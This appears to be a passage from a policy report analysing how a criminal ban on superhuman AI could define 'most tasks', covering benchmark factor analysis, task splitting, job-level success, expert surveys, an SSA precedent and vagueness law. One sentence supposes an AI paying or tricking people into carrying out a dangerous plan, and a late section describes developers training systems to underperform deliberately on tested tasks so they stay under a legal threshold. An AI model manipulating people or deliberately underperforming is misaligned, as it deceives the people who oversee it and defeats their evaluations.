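The choice of tasks and weights may matter less than it seems. If the systems that do best on one set of tasks also do best on every other, a drafter can pick almost any reasonable set and get a similar ranking. In people, this pattern is the basis for the general ability known as *g*. Several groups have looked for the same pattern in AI systems.

Four sources estimate how much of the variation in AI models' test scores one underlying dimension can explain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, treats models like people taking a battery of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) does the same with a larger sample. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark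 Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses data from a research organization that tracks AI progress.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About half |

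For comparison, Krakauer gives a typical range of 40–60% for people. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found that one general factor fits leaderboard results, though it leaves some correlations between particular tests unexplained. For example, models that did well on a test of common sense tended to do slightly worse than expected on one about popular misconceptions.

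Time may explain part of this. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so even unrelated abilities would appear to rise together in a sample from 2019 to 2025. Krakauer checks this by estimating the score expected from each model's release date and analysing only how far the model was above or below it. One dimension still explains 77% of the variation, which suggests that a model that is better at programming than expected for its release date is usually better than expected at science too.

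The pattern may be weakening. On four benchmarks, one dimension explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released afterwards. Krakauer suggests that models trained to reason at length have improved more at hard problems than at recalling facts. But the last group has only four models, so one dimension would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* acknowledges that the data can't confirm a second factor.

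Krakauer also removes the general dimension and finds that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24. This is weaker evidence of specialization than it sounds, because the average would be close to −0.25 whatever the models are like. When five benchmarks depend almost equally on the general dimension, what remains of each model's scores has to add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation toward that value. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science are still positively correlated after the adjustment, as are school arithmetic and short programming tasks.

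Epoch AI has also compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between two rankings is 0.73, where 1 means the same order. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates pushes these figures up.

Because of this agreement, Epoch can combine dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models from different years on a single "general capability" scale. The index has no natural point at which a system becomes superintelligent. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in ability as going from 85 to 100. If a legislature set a pass mark on the index to avoid choosing weights, somebody would still have to decide which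 score meant "better than humans", and at which tasks.

That decision makes the choice of tasks matter again, because a legal definition sets a required level of performance, and correlation shows only whether models that do better at one task also do better at another. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in product design, and the human standard is 60 in both. The scores in the two subjects correlate perfectly, but all three models beat the human standard in mathematics and miss it in design, so the verdict depends on which subject the definition counts.

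The models are improving on the tests of mental abilities, on GDPval and on the freelance projects, but how close they are to people depends on the measure.

Factor analysis can also miss the weaknesses that matter most to a verdict, such as memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. The samples consist mostly of popular benchmarks, on which developers work to raise their scores, and include none for comforting the bereaved or running a blackmail scheme. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* attributes the strong general factor partly to a flaw in the tests, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Some studies find one factor and others find two or three, which the *ADELE technical blog* attributes to narrow sets of benchmarks and changes in the models being compared.

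Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI also found a second, barely significant dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out as good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It takes this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

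The difference matters for a ban. In a deep world, regulators could predict dangerous abilities by testing a few ordinary ones, so a drafter could leave nearly any ability out of the definition without much harm. In a contingent world, a company could hold back the abilities the law counted while improving the others. Correlations from past models would then be a poor guide, because the companies that built those models had no legal reason to make them uneven.

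### Whether progress would settle the dispute

If all the measures keep rising, a system that passes on one task set and fails on another may soon pass on both. The choice of tasks would then affect only when the ban first applied.

By a rough calculation, a law that banned systems able to do "most" of the work might apply a little over a year later if it used the Remote Labor Index instead of GDPval. The best GDPval score was already close to 50% in autumn 2025. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% that autumn to about 16% the following July. Failures per success fell from 39 to about 5, so the odds of success improved roughly 7.5-fold in nine months. If the odds kept improving at that rate, an agent would complete half the projects in early 2027.

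This projection is a straight line through two data points, and the newer agents also had a better test setup. The remaining projects may be harder, or an advance in handling design software might make many of them easy at once. Reason cites METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which would shorten the delay if it applied here. But that estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and producing a bathroom design that a client likes isn't one.

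During a year's delay, companies could release several generations of models, and those releases would be legal under one test and crimes under the other. Under some definitions the delay would never end, because no system can far outperform people at tasks people already get right.

The larger problem is that the measures converge only if development continues, and a ban is supposed to stop it. Under a GDPval test with a pass mark of 50%, companies would have had to stop at about the level of the best models of late 2025, when agents could complete only a few percent of freelance projects. Under a Remote Labor Index test with the same pass mark, companies could have continued until their agents completed half of those projects, and the resulting systems would be far more capable.

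## How finely tasks are cut

The benchmark GDPval counts single tasks, while the Remote Labor Index counts whole freelance projects. Anyone who reports a share of tasks has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, and that decision can change the share even if the AI system stays the same.

Suppose a system is better than people at eight tasks out of ten, so its coverage is 80%. Someone then rewrites the list and splits each of the two failures into five smaller tasks, and the system fails all of those too. It now succeeds at 8 tasks out of 18, or 44%. If the writer splits the eight successes instead, the system succeeds at 40 out of 42, or 95%. With a parts for each success and b parts for each failure, the result is:

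coverage = 8a / (8a + 2b)

Whoever writes the task list can bring a system's coverage as close to 0% or 100% as they like by splitting the tasks it fails or the tasks it passes. If the threshold is "most", meaning more than half, splitting each failed task into four is just enough to make the system legal, because its coverage is then exactly 50%.

A careful analyst with no stake in the result might still produce a list that favours AI, because office procedures that already have a written manual are probably easier to split into separate entries than comforting a patient. O*NET has a single entry for acute care nurses that reads "Set up, operate, or monitor invasive equipment and devices", which another analyst could reasonably have written as three. A drafter could also count at any of the database's several coarser levels.

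### Fixing the weights before the split

A drafter can remove the effect by giving each of the ten original tasks a weight of 0.1 before anyone splits them. The parts of a task then share its weight, so each of five parts counts for 0.02. Coverage stays at 0.80 whether the failures are split (8 × 0.1) or the successes are (40 × 0.02).

But somebody also chose the ten original tasks. If the drafter had started from the list of 18 and fixed equal weights then, coverage would have stayed at 44% however anyone split the tasks afterwards. Fixing the weights stops later editors from changing the result by splitting tasks, but the drafter still has to justify the original weights by something other than the number of entries, such as hours, wages or danger, and each of those has its own problems.

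Computer scientists have a similar problem with benchmarks, because two tests that look different may measure the same skill. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes that adding a redundant copy of a task should not change the result, though it can change a simple average. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes one method that meets this condition, Nash averaging. The method treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses among AI systems and an opponent chooses among tasks. Extra copies of a task give the opponent no new options, so they don't affect the scores.

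This is useful for ranking many systems but would work badly in a trial. With only one system to judge, the opponent would always choose the task the system does worst on. The score would be the system's lowest result, so almost every system would be legal.

The parts of a task are also rarely exact copies. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) points out that guarantees of this kind can fail when a copy differs even slightly from the original. It offers weights that tolerate near-copies but require a measure of how far apart any two tasks are, so somebody would have to decide, for example, how similar a contract's payment clause is to its termination clause.

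Even with fixed weights, splitting tasks raises coverage if the system does better on the parts than on the whole. Suppose it fails the two hard tasks only because it gets one of the five parts of each wrong. If the drafter splits both tasks into their parts, the system earns credit for the other eight, and coverage rises from 0.80 to 0.96.

Splitting a long task into shorter ones would probably raise a model's score. METR measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May 2026 this figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such a model would probably fail an eight-hour project more often than it would fail any one of the project's four two-hour pieces.

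### Whether tasks have natural boundaries

A drafter could avoid all this if tasks came in natural units that everyone counted the same way. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues argue that AI research has no such units. An airliner designer knows what a change in wind speed or runway length means for the aircraft, but AI researchers pick tasks case by case, with no general account of how tasks relate.

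Thórisson and colleagues want a theory that would let researchers compare tasks, describe them at different levels of abstraction, estimate the time and energy they need, measure their complexity, break them into basic elements, and build new ones. They conclude that "a theory like this does not exist yet". They also note that people can divide a task into subtasks in various ways, and that researchers almost always do it by hand.

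They sketch what it might look like for physical tasks. One idea is to list every possible sequence of actions and calculate what fraction succeed. For a task with several consecutive steps, the fractions for each step are multiplied. They also describe a simple driving task in which a vehicle has to cover a certain distance on a frictionless surface with limited energy. The quickest method is to use all the energy in the first second and coast for about 1.9 seconds. A slower method uses a little power the whole way.

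That example suggests why natural boundaries between tasks are hard to find. The quick method has two obvious steps, accelerating and coasting, while the slow one has only one. Because the steps depend on the method, a list of the steps people take may be a poor description of how an AI system does the same task.

Economists also treat the boundaries between tasks as something people choose. *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021) models firms as choosing both how to divide production into steps and whether a person or a machine does each one. A factory that buys new machines may therefore divide the work differently.

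In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) apply a similar idea to AI. In their model, a firm can give AI an unbroken chain of steps. The chain may include a step that people do better, because handing the work back to a person for that one step would cost too much. They also find in data on existing automation that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. Four suitable steps in a row can therefore save a firm more than four scattered ones, although a list of tasks would count four in either case. The model also implies that a prosecutor can't prove an AI is better than people at a step just by showing that firms use it for that step.

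The demand scales of Zhou and colleagues avoid some of this problem because they estimate the level of demand at which a system starts to fail, rather than counting its successes. But a rater still has to decide whether to rate a whole project or its parts, and the project may be more demanding than any one part.

### Tasks and occupations in expert surveys

AI researchers give very different forecasts for tasks and for occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of people who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, counted 2,778 responses from 18,459 working e-mail addresses (15%). Random subsets of the respondents each answered one of two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything.

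| | Tasks | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
| Wording | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can accomplish each one "better and more cheaply than human workers" |
| Number of respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
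| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

Both questions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

The 69-year gap is hard to justify from the questions' wording. If machines can do every task better than people, they should be able to do every job, unless a job contains something that isn't a task. The occupation question once refers to an occupation as "the task". Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

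They mention two differences between the questions. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a real surgeon may have made respondents more cautious.

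Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest two more explanations in their 2024 preprint. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, makes a similar mistake to the second. It describes the occupation estimate as requiring economic deployment, although the question's wording explicitly ruled this out.

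The gap also appears in the raw data, which Adamczewski (2024) examined in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, so it isn't a product of how the researchers combined the answers. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, the median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

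Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of the same one and pools the answers, which gives a 50% chance by 2073. That is reasonable for a headline, but a court can't average two definitions of a crime. Adamczewski also looked at 20 publications that cited the survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, and six of those gave only the date for tasks. A legislator who relied on these publications would probably not learn that the other date existed.

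The survey's forecasts date from 2023, when respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. By 2026, an OpenAI model had produced a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Grace's *FAQ* on the survey mentions a further round in 2024, with results due soon.

A newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, from April and May 2026, combines tasks and occupations in one definition of AGI. To qualify, a commercial system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expected year was 2050. The survey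 can't show whether the gap has closed, because the institute didn't ask about tasks and occupations separately.

People also seem to expect less of AI when they think about a whole job than when they think about a single achievement. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. Workers may know about parts of their jobs that no task list includes, or they may overestimate how hard their own work is to replace.

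### When one weak step spoils the job

A job may be harder to automate than most of its tasks because, in many jobs, one badly done step spoils the rest. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas traces this theory to a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

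In the simplest version, a job succeeds only if every step does, and the steps succeed or fail independently:

chance of completing the job = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here qᵢ is the chance of success at step i. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* gives realistic values for qᵢ. By the third quarter of 2025, models completed more than 70% of text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. If the trend continues, they will complete between 88% and 97% of such tasks by 2030.

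| Success at each step | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 88% | 53% | 28% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% |

A model that succeeds at 70% of tasks would therefore complete only 3% of jobs made of ten such tasks. This estimate is too low if the model can notice its mistakes and try again. With one independent second attempt at each failed task, its success rate per task rises to 91%, and its chance of completing all ten rises to 39%. The results from the Remote Labor Index don't fit multiplication either, since agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

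For a ban, the more important comparison is with people, who also make mistakes. Suppose a job has nine routine steps and one hard one:

| Who does the job | Success at each routine step | Success at the hard step | Success at the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| System A | 99% | 10% | 9% |
| System B | 94% | 90% | 52% |

System A beats the person at nine steps out of ten but completes the job less than a third as often as the person does. System B beats the person at only one step but is much better than the person at the whole job. If each step counts as a task, a law against systems that outperform people at most tasks would ban A and permit B. That is the opposite of what the law should do if its aim is to stop machines that can do what people do.

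Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the theory to AI and employment. They argue that the usual exposure indices, which add up the automation risk of separate tasks, overstate job losses when the quality of one task affects the value of the others, because the losses depend on where the bottlenecks are. The coverage formula also adds up separate tasks, so it could mislead legislators in the same way if they care about coverage because they fear unemployment.

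Gans and Goldfarb also assume that when a machine takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the rest. Someone who used to spend an hour on each of eight tasks can spend two hours on each of the remaining four, and will probably do them better. A statute would then have to specify whether an AI must beat a person who does the whole job or one who has twice as long for the hard parts.

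The theory has limits. A casino cashier who handles cheques well and card advances badly has still done half the job. A system can also get help with a weak step. If it is bad at one part of a dangerous plan, it might pay a person to do that part or trick them into it, so the weakness shouldn't much reassure someone worried about losing control of AI.

### What one unit should be in a statute

Imagine an economy with ten jobs of ten tasks each. System C is better than people at nine tasks in every job. System D is better than people at every task in six jobs and at none in the other four. Assume for simplicity that a system has to be better at every task in a job to be better at the whole job.

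| The law bans a system that outperforms people at… | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | Banned (90%) | Banned (60%) |
| Most whole jobs | Legal (0%) | Banned (60%) |
| At least 90% of the tasks in every job | Banned | Legal |

The third rule resembles the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a looser definition in a 2019 survey, requiring machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of all the tasks in O*NET. Machines could meet that definition and still fail at every task in some occupations.

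The sponsors' summary of S. 5493 refers to "domains or tasks", so it doesn't settle which unit to count. A prosecutor could count the tasks System C can do, and the defence could reply that C can't do any whole job. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Bell v. United States* (1955), where a man had driven two women across a state line for prostitution in one trip. Because Congress had not clearly said what the unit was, the Court resolved the doubt in the defendant's favour and held that this was one offence rather than two. If judges did the same here, they would use whichever unit gave the system the lower score.

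An analyst has less room to move the boundaries of a whole project than those of a task or an occupation, because a client and a freelancer agreed on where the work began and ended before anyone used it to test an AI. Testing whole projects also reveals a weak step that an average over a list of tasks would hide. But projects overrepresent work that people can buy in separate pieces, and leave out much of what a manager or a nurse does over a year.

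A drafter could fix the weights for broad groups, such as occupations, and then test systems on complete pieces of work within each group. Splitting a task would no longer give its group more influence, and a system would get no credit for work it only partly finished. The law would also have to state how much human help the system may have, since a person who corrects one bad step can turn a failure into a success.

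The definition would also need a rule for when separate AI systems count as one. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, machines only had to meet the standard "collectively", so a hundred narrow programs could meet it together. If a ban instead applied to each system separately, a company could avoid it by selling ten models that each did one step of a job and leaving the customer to connect them.

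## Who writes the list and keeps it current

After choosing the tasks, weights and units, a legislature would still have to put them into law, and someone would have to revise them as work changed. The legislature could write the list into the statute, adopt a dated edition of an outside database such as O*NET, or tell a regulator to write the list. It could also have a panel of experts decide each case, or enact an open-ended phrase and let the courts interpret it.

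| Method | Notice to developers | Speed of revision | Exposure to lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| List in the statute | Good | Slow, because every change needs a new act | High whenever legislators reopen the statute |
| Dated edition of an outside database | Good | None until the legislature names a newer edition | Low at first, because the database has another purpose |
| Regulator's list | Good after publication | Weeks to years | Constant, mostly from the companies it regulates |
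| Expert panel | Poor until the panel has decided some cases | Fast | Mostly over who sits on the panel |
| Open phrase | Poor | Slow, one case at a time | Low, though rich defendants can pay for more experts and appeals |

These ratings are rough because small changes in wording can alter them. If a statute adopted O*NET "as updated from time to time", for example, the list would stay fairly current, but the people who run the database could change a criminal law by deleting a task. A federal regulation that incorporates an outside document adopts only the edition it names, which avoids this problem. But a named edition of O*NET would soon fall behind, since the programme now takes four to five years to survey all its occupations.

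American drug law shows that a regulator can extend a criminal list quickly. Congress wrote the first schedules of controlled drugs into a 1970 statute and let the attorney general add to them. If a new drug poses an imminent hazard, he or she can add it temporarily after 30 days' notice, a power the Supreme Court upheld in *Touby v. United States* (1991). ControlAI's British draft gives the Home Secretary a similar power over precursor skills. But a regulator who added "negotiation" to a list of tasks would also have to supply a test and a human standard, which a listed drug doesn't need because a chemist can confirm that a powder contains it.

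A regulator would also be easy to lobby. A few AI companies would care about every entry on the list, while most voters would never read it. The regulator couldn't simply refuse to meet those companies, because they would have many of the test results it needed.

### The disability benefits precedent

Disability benefits in the United States already depend partly on an official list of work. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to adults whose medical conditions keep them from working. Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) describes how officials decide a claim in five steps:

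1. If the claimant earns more than a set amount, which was $1,620 a month for most people in 2025, they refuse the claim.
2. They also refuse it unless the claimant has a severe condition that has lasted, or will probably last, at least a year or until death.
3. If the condition is as serious as those on SSA's list of medical conditions, the claimant counts as disabled.
4. Otherwise, officials assess what the claimant can still do. They refuse the claim if the claimant could still do a job held in the past five years.
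5. If not, they decide whether the claimant could switch to a different kind of job that is available "in significant numbers" across the country, given the person's age, education and experience. A claimant who couldn't counts as disabled.

In 2022, the fifth step accounted for 36% of initial refusals of disability insurance and 44% of refusals to adults in a separate programme for people with little income.

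At this step, officials have to show that suitable work exists. They rely mainly on the Labor Department's Dictionary of Occupational Titles, first produced in 1938, which describes more than 12,000 occupations. If a claimant exactly matches a rule in SSA's tables, the rule decides the case. For example, someone aged 55 or over who can do only sedentary work, didn't finish high school and has only unskilled experience counts as disabled. More often, no rule fits exactly, and officials can generally refuse benefits by naming three occupations the claimant could still do, as long as the jobs exist in more than a few places.

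The Labor Department last updated the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1991, and most of its entries date from 1977. The Social Security Administration built its tables from an even older edition, published in the 1960s. As a result, officials could deny a claimant benefits for being able to work as a microfilm processor, a job that hardly exists any more, according to Government Executive's *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after agency drops regulatory overhaul* (2025).

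In June 2024, the US Social Security Administration told officials to stop using 114 of the occupations in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles to refuse disability claims. These occupations included telegrapher, photoradio operator and reptile farmer. The agency also required stronger evidence for another 13, including nut sorter and addresser. The 127 occupations made up only about 1% of the Dictionary.

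The Dictionary also lacks weights, because it doesn't include how many people do each job. Officials need those counts to decide whether work exists in significant numbers. Federal statisticians count workers in 867 broader groups, and SSA has no set method for dividing a group's workers among its Dictionary entries. If a group has 50,000 workers and 25 entries, an equal split gives each entry 2,000 jobs, even an entry for work that died out in the 1980s. SSA also hasn't said how many jobs are "significant", so this test has a task set but no agreed weights or pass mark.

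Courts have noticed these weaknesses. *The Dictionary of Occupational Titles, Structure, History, Reliability, and Validity* quotes a 2002 case, *Donahue v. Barnhart*, in which the appeals judges asked where the Dictionary's information came from and neither side knew.

### Attempts to replace the Dictionary

The Labor Department replaced the Dictionary with O*NET in 1998, but SSA decided that O*NET had too little detail on the physical demands of jobs and nothing on their mental demands. In 2008, SSA set up an expert panel to advise on a new system. It later planned to introduce the system starting in fiscal year 2016. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began collecting data nationwide in 2015. By 2024, SSA had committed more than $300 million to the project.

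The Social Security Administration's (SSA) *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project* reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed about 60,000 establishments and published results for 477 occupations in February 2024. But SSA can't use the data until it changes its regulations and finishes new software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SSA had no action plan or target date for either. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) adds that SSA withdrew an earlier proposed rule in January 2021, before publishing it, and later put the software on hold until it could change the rules.

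SSA tried again in 2025 and failed for political reasons. It combined the new data with other changes to the disability rules, including a plan to reduce or remove the role of a claimant's age. Critics warned that hundreds of thousands of people could lose benefits. Axios' *Social Security not planning major disability overhaul amid criticism* (2025) reports that the head of an advocacy group sought and received assurances at the White House that November that the change wouldn't happen. Both parties had wanted newer job data for years, but the update was dropped with the rest of the package. One claimants' lawyer, quoted by Government Executive, said that stopping the package was "worth a delay" in updating the data.

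SSA had still not replaced the Dictionary in late 2026. Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* reports that the agenda published in July leaves out the overhaul, and Social Security Administration's *SSA 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) doesn't list a rule on job data among the agency's priorities. SSA revised its guidance in October for people who can do only some sedentary work, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026). Officials must still judge how far a claimant's limitations reduce the "occupational base", the unskilled occupations open to someone at a given level of strength. SSA puts the sedentary base at about 200 occupations, a count from a 1966 publication.

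### What the precedent suggests for a ban

The same agency has kept its list of medical conditions much more current. GAO reports that SSA reviews that list every three to five years, and that it revised the rules for 14 of the 15 body systems between 2011 and early 2025. The exception was heart disease, whose rules date from 2006.

One likely reason for the difference is that SSA writes the medical list itself and can revise one part at a time. The Labor Department ran the Dictionary, stopped updating it, and later replaced it with O*NET, a database that SSA couldn't use. A ban that relied on O*NET would carry the same risk. The department maintains O*NET for its own reasons, which protects the database from AI lobbyists, but it could also replace O*NET without considering the effect on the ban.

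Obsolete jobs on the list can only hurt someone claiming benefits, because officials need only three suitable jobs to refuse a claim. Under a ban on systems that outperform people at most tasks, an obsolete task could count for or against an AI, depending on whether the AI is good at it. It often would be, because many tasks disappear when machines take them over. Removing those tasks would then lower the share of listed tasks at which the system outperforms people, perhaps enough to make it legal, so a routine update could be worth billions to a company.

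A legislature could require updates by a deadline. A Senate bill by Bill Cassidy and Sherrod Brown would have made SSA use updated job data within a year and renew the data every three years after that. But agencies can miss deadlines. Congress asked SSA for annual progress reports, and GAO found that the agency hadn't sent one since April 2022. A ban would need a rule for what happens when the regulator misses a deadline. Keeping the old list in force seems safer than letting the ban lapse, because a lapse would give companies a reason to delay the new list.

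### Fair notice and *Johnson v. United States*

SSA has managed for decades with an outdated list and an undefined threshold. A criminal statute would face a stricter constitutional test, which the Supreme Court applied in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The case concerned the Armed Career Criminal Act, which sets a minimum of 15 years in prison for people who illegally possess a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Its definition of a violent felony included any crime that presents a "serious potential risk of physical injury to another". A lower court had decided that this covered Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun and had sentenced him to 15 years.

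Courts applying this clause had to picture the earlier crime in "the ordinary case" and decide whether that version was dangerous enough; they couldn't consider what the defendant had done. For burglary, a judge had to guess whether a typical burglar enters an empty house by day or an occupied one at night.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck the clause down. As the National Association for Public Defense explains, the Court found "grave uncertainty" about how to estimate a crime's risk, and further uncertainty about how much risk was enough for the clause to apply. Together, the two uncertainties denied defendants fair notice and invited judges to enforce the law arbitrarily. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar clause in immigration law because it had the same two faults.

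The cognitive part of S. 5493, as press accounts describe it, has two similar gaps. A judge would have to imagine a normal range of cognitive tasks and then decide how much of that range was enough. The Court said in *Johnson* that a vague law isn't valid merely because it clearly covers some conduct, so a prosecutor couldn't save the clause by pointing out that it would obviously ban a machine better than everyone at everything.

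There is also a good argument that the comparison fails. The Court said it didn't doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone really did. An AI system is a real thing that both sides can test, so nobody has to imagine a typical one. Rory Little suggested on SCOTUSblog that the real problem in *Johnson* may have been the rule that made courts ignore the facts of the earlier crime. No published account of S. 5493 includes such a rule. The Court was also slow to act. Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in dissent that it had rejected the same argument twice in the previous eight years.

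The two laws differ, but less than they seem to. A test can show that a system drafts contracts better than lawyers and comforts patients worse than nurses, but it can't show how much either task should count, so the judge would still have to imagine that. An engineer would also have to predict the verdict before there was a system to test. The comparison with *Johnson* seems strongest if the bill refers to "most domains or tasks", because "most" requires a total. With "a broad range", a jury could at least look through the actual results and decide whether they were varied enough.

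A court might also save the clause by interpreting it narrowly. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague fraud law to bribes and kickbacks instead of striking it down. If a court similarly limited S. 5493 to systems that beat people at nearly everything, judges would be choosing the pass mark, probably a higher one than the sponsors wanted.

### The panel for verifying AGI

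OpenAI and Microsoft tried using a panel in a contract. OpenAI's technology licence to Microsoft originally covered only what it developed before AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. The Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague for that. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a news report that an undisclosed 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. This test needs no list of tasks, but a very popular product of modest ability could meet it.

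In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration it made of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't name the panel's members or describe the tasks or pass mark they would use.

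The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and process hadn't changed, but they amended the agreement two months later. OpenAI (2026) said that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a cap. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect, which is the natural reading, though the full contract isn't public. The payments no longer depended on a panel's agreement when OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September.

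The arrangement therefore seems to have lasted about six months, and neither announcement includes a verdict. OpenAI said the amendment gave both companies more predictability, although they may have had other commercial reasons for it. A defendant can't renegotiate a criminal law the way companies can renegotiate a contract whose terms prove awkward.

A panel for a ban would also need more power than the OpenAI panel, which could act only after the company declared AGI. That limit made sense for OpenAI because a verified declaration would have ended its payments. Under a ban, no developer would want to declare a superintelligence, so the panel would have to be able to open a case itself and demand access to the system.

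The panel could give developers fair notice by ruling on their plans in advance, as the Internal Revenue Service does for some tax questions. Having several members score separately would also give more reliable results than using a single scorer, which Aguilera Briones admits is a limitation of the comparison of AGI definitions. The members would still need shared criteria, or each new appointment could change the law.

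### How much of the list to publish

If a regulator published every task in its test, developers could train their systems for it. Under a ban, they would want their systems to fail, which is much easier than passing. A company could take a system that beat people at 52 of 100 tasks and train it to do two of those badly, leaving it ahead at only 50, which is no longer most of the tasks.

A secret list would prevent this but give developers no notice. OpenAI and Microsoft could use an undisclosed definition of AGI because both knew what it was, but a criminal law also binds people who had no part in writing it.

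A sensible compromise is to publish the categories of tasks, the weights, the human standard and the pass mark, but keep the test items secret. Driving tests work roughly like this, since learners know which manoeuvres to practise but not which streets they will be tested on. Burnell and colleagues also want to keep the questions private in their tests of mental abilities.

The regulator could also publish practice items. If it drew 400 practice items and 400 secret ones at random from the same pool and weighted them equally, a system's two scores would be within about seven percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A company whose system scored 40% on the practice items could be fairly confident that the system would stay below a pass mark of 50% on the secret ones, provided the company hadn't trained it on the practice items.

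Separating the categories from the items also makes updates easier. Bureau of Labor Statistics research cited on SSA's project page found that updating job data every five to ten years is enough to capture changes in what jobs require. AI may shorten that period, but broad categories such as legal drafting or patient care could probably still last several years. The regulator would have to replace the items much more often, because some would leak.

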